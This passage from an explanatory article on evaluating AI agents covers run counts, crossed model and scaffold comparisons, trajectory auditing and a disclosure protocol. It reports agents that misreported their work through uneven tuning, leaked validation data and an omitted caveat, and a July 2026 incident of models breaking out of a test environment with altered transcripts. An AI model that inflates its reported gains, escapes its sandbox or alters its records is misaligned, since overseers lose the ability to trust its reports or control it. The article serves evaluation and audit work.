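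A faulty analysis can still pass both checks. Suppose rich areas have both smaller classes and better exam results, and class size itself makes no difference. An agent that concludes that small classes improve results is wrong, but it will still say yes to the real data and no to the shuffled data, because shuffling removes the misleading correlation just as it would remove a real effect. Rewolinski and colleagues also tested mainly one agent, on public datasets that it may have seen in training.

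### Is it the model, the scaffold or more searching?

The smallest useful crossed comparison tests the old and new models in both the old and new scaffolds, giving four combinations. If the new model does better in both scaffolds, the case that the model has improved is much stronger.

A fair comparison also requires the same amount of searching for good settings with each method. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compared two methods of training a classifier. The new method got 215 of 240 validation cases right and the old one got 205. But the agent had fitted the old method once and the new one 99 times with different settings, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

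Another control is to restrict the agent to tuning. *Automating ML for Science* ran Claude Opus 4.6 four times on each of six scientific problems, then allowed it only to adjust the settings of the existing method, with the same budget. Any gain beyond the restricted run must come from something other than tuning, though it may still be routine engineering. On one problem about images of Mars, most of the gain came from switching to a stronger existing model, and the gain reappeared in every run. On another, the gain depended on a new way of stating the training objective. The agent found this in only two of the four runs, so a single run could have made the agent look either inventive or ordinary.

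The number of runs needed depends on the size of the gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of Δ points at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

n = 15.7 × σ² / Δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), the median σ for coding agents was 1.5 points. A 2-point gap then takes about 9 runs per agent and a 1-point gap about 36.

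Few developers can run their agents enough times to confirm every gain they claim. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) collected the margins reported in nine papers on methods that improve agents automatically, and the median was 3.4 points. Confirming a 3.4-point margin would take 5 runs per method on a spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench. Confirming a 1.2-point margin, the lower quartile, would take 33 runs per method on the spreadsheet benchmark and 181 on Terminal-Bench.

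Scores that barely change between runs can also mislead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed set of tests can give the same score to runs that went very differently. Stable scores then show that the grading is consistent, but not that the agent works the same way each time.

### What can a trajectory reveal?

Sun, Yan and colleagues also give an example of a gain that disappeared once someone checked where the data came from. In a small task based on a publicly reported problem, OpenAI's Codex had to choose the best of several classifiers. The baseline trained on 200 samples and got 86 of 120 validation cases right. Another version trained on 80 more samples and got 90 right, so Codex chose it and reported a gain of 3.3 percentage points.

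In a second run, Sun, Yan and colleagues added a review step that made Codex inspect the evidence behind a result before reporting it. Codex traced the 80 extra samples and found that 8 were slightly altered validation records. It told the user and kept the baseline. Those 8 records could account for all four extra correct answers. Training on only the other 72 would show whether any of the gain was real. The researchers ran each condition once, so the example doesn't show how reliably the review step works.

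Thousands of trajectories are too many to read by hand, so researchers are testing whether language models can do it. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from their agent's final report on classifying stars and falsified 25 of them, for instance by inflating a number or deleting a caveat. They repeated this with five different selections. An auditor based on GPT-5.6-Sol then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

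The auditor's F1 score was 0.965 with the agent's full record and 0.268 with the report alone. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors found. An auditor that found 24 of the 25 false claims and raised one false alarm would score 0.96. Luo and colleagues also found that their auditor did little better than chance without logs and code.

The record also has to be well organised. An ordinary coding agent used the same validation set to choose its model and to evaluate it, but its report dropped this important warning. The auditor read the agent's files and missed the omission in all three attempts. The evidence was in the files, but it was scattered across separate experiments.

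Queen and colleagues also planted 36 errors in a paper and gave eight people an hour to find errors in it. The four who had the paper, the code, the full record and an AI auditor found an average of 3.5 planted errors each. The four who had only the paper and the code, and couldn't use AI, averaged 0.25. Of the 33 problems the first group reported, 14 matched a planted error, compared with 1 of 21 in the other group. Even with the auditor, each person missed about 90% of the planted errors on average.

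These experiments mostly test whether a report matches the record. An agent that validates its model badly and describes this accurately would pass. The F1 score also doesn't give the rate of false alarms. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured both rates for a model that checks work produced by another company's model:

| Material | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged |
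|---|---|---|
| General Python code | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Scientific code | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| Results that are wrong in the log and the report alike | 23 of 25 | 12 of 74 |
| Data tables with planted faults | 65 of 140 | 4 of 140 |

The two figures for code count an item as flagged if it was flagged in any of eight readings. The general code was a hard test because all the faulty programs had already passed the tests their author could see. Dong checked the 12 flagged results that were supposed to be sound and found that 8 had real defects, introduced by accident when the test was built.

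False alarms matter most when faults are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 runs contain a fault. At the rates for scientific code, the auditor would flag about 7 of the 10 faulty runs but also 32 of the 90 sound ones, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct. At the rates for data tables, it would flag only about 5 of the 10 faulty runs, but nearly two-thirds of its flags would be correct. Dong cut false alarms on scientific code from 68.7% to 36.0% by describing the task as one step of a program instead of the whole problem, but this also cut detection from 87.7% to 72.8%.

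The auditing model missed all 20 examples of duplicated rows and all 20 of a shuffled target column. Duplicates are a common source of leakage, and a few lines of code can find them. A program that Dong wrote from the tables' documentation caught 92 of the 140 faulty tables without a false alarm, and the program and the model together caught 112. For reported results, a program that traced every number to its source caught all 49 reports that didn't match their files, but none of the 25 whose files were consistently wrong. The model caught 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code.

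In rare cases, the record of a run may be false. Angulo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which models broke out of a test environment for hacking skills, and investigators found that the transcripts had been altered. For such cases, Angulo and colleagues recommend monitoring the test environment's boundary from outside.

### What should a published score come with?

Angulo and colleagues propose a form with four fields for every published score:

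- the score for each important group of tasks, with its uncertainty
- the scaffold and its version, the budget, the number of attempts and how the developer chose between them
- for each type of contamination, whether the evaluator controlled it
- whether anyone can generate new versions of the test

"Unknown" is a valid entry on the form, since outsiders can't inspect most models' training data. For data-science agents, the form also needs entries for hardware, outside knowledge and test-set feedback, which a user proposed for MLE-bench's leaderboard.

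Current practice falls far short of this. Angulo and colleagues reviewed 38 company reports and evaluation papers and found that 13% fully described the scaffold and budget, and none addressed all five types of contamination. The percentages are rough because the two people who coded the documents often disagreed. Readers can easily see when an entry on the form is missing, but they can't tell from the form whether an entry is false.

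### A protocol, cheapest gains first

The following order puts the practices that reveal the most for their cost at the top:

1. Disclose the conditions. Developers fill in the form and publish their code and trajectories. The benchmark's makers refuse entries with blank fields but accept "unknown". Readers don't take "unknown" to mean "none".
2. Protect the test. Makers keep the answers and the grader off the agent's machine and score one submission per run. Developers choose that submission with their own validation data, and block or log web access.
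3. Withhold the data. Makers rerun the questions without the files for each new generation of models and publish that score beside the normal one. Readers distrust a gain if the score without data has risen by as much.
4. Repeat the runs on the same tasks. Developers run the old and new agents at least three times each and report the average and its standard error. Readers ignore a lead smaller than about two standard errors.
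5. Audit the trajectories. Makers use programs to find duplicate rows and mismatched numbers, then have a language model read the rest. People check its flags and a sample of what it passed.
6. Add data with no signal. Makers include a few such tasks, and developers give credit for "nothing here" when they train agents. A reader with an important question of their own can shuffle the columns and run the agent ten times on each version.
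7. Test the old and new agents on several hundred fresh tasks. This is the most direct measure of how much of a gain is real, but also one of the most expensive, so makers could share the cost and replace some of the tasks each year.
8. Cross models with scaffolds. Developers need this only if they credit the gain to the model. A reader who is choosing a complete agent can skip it.
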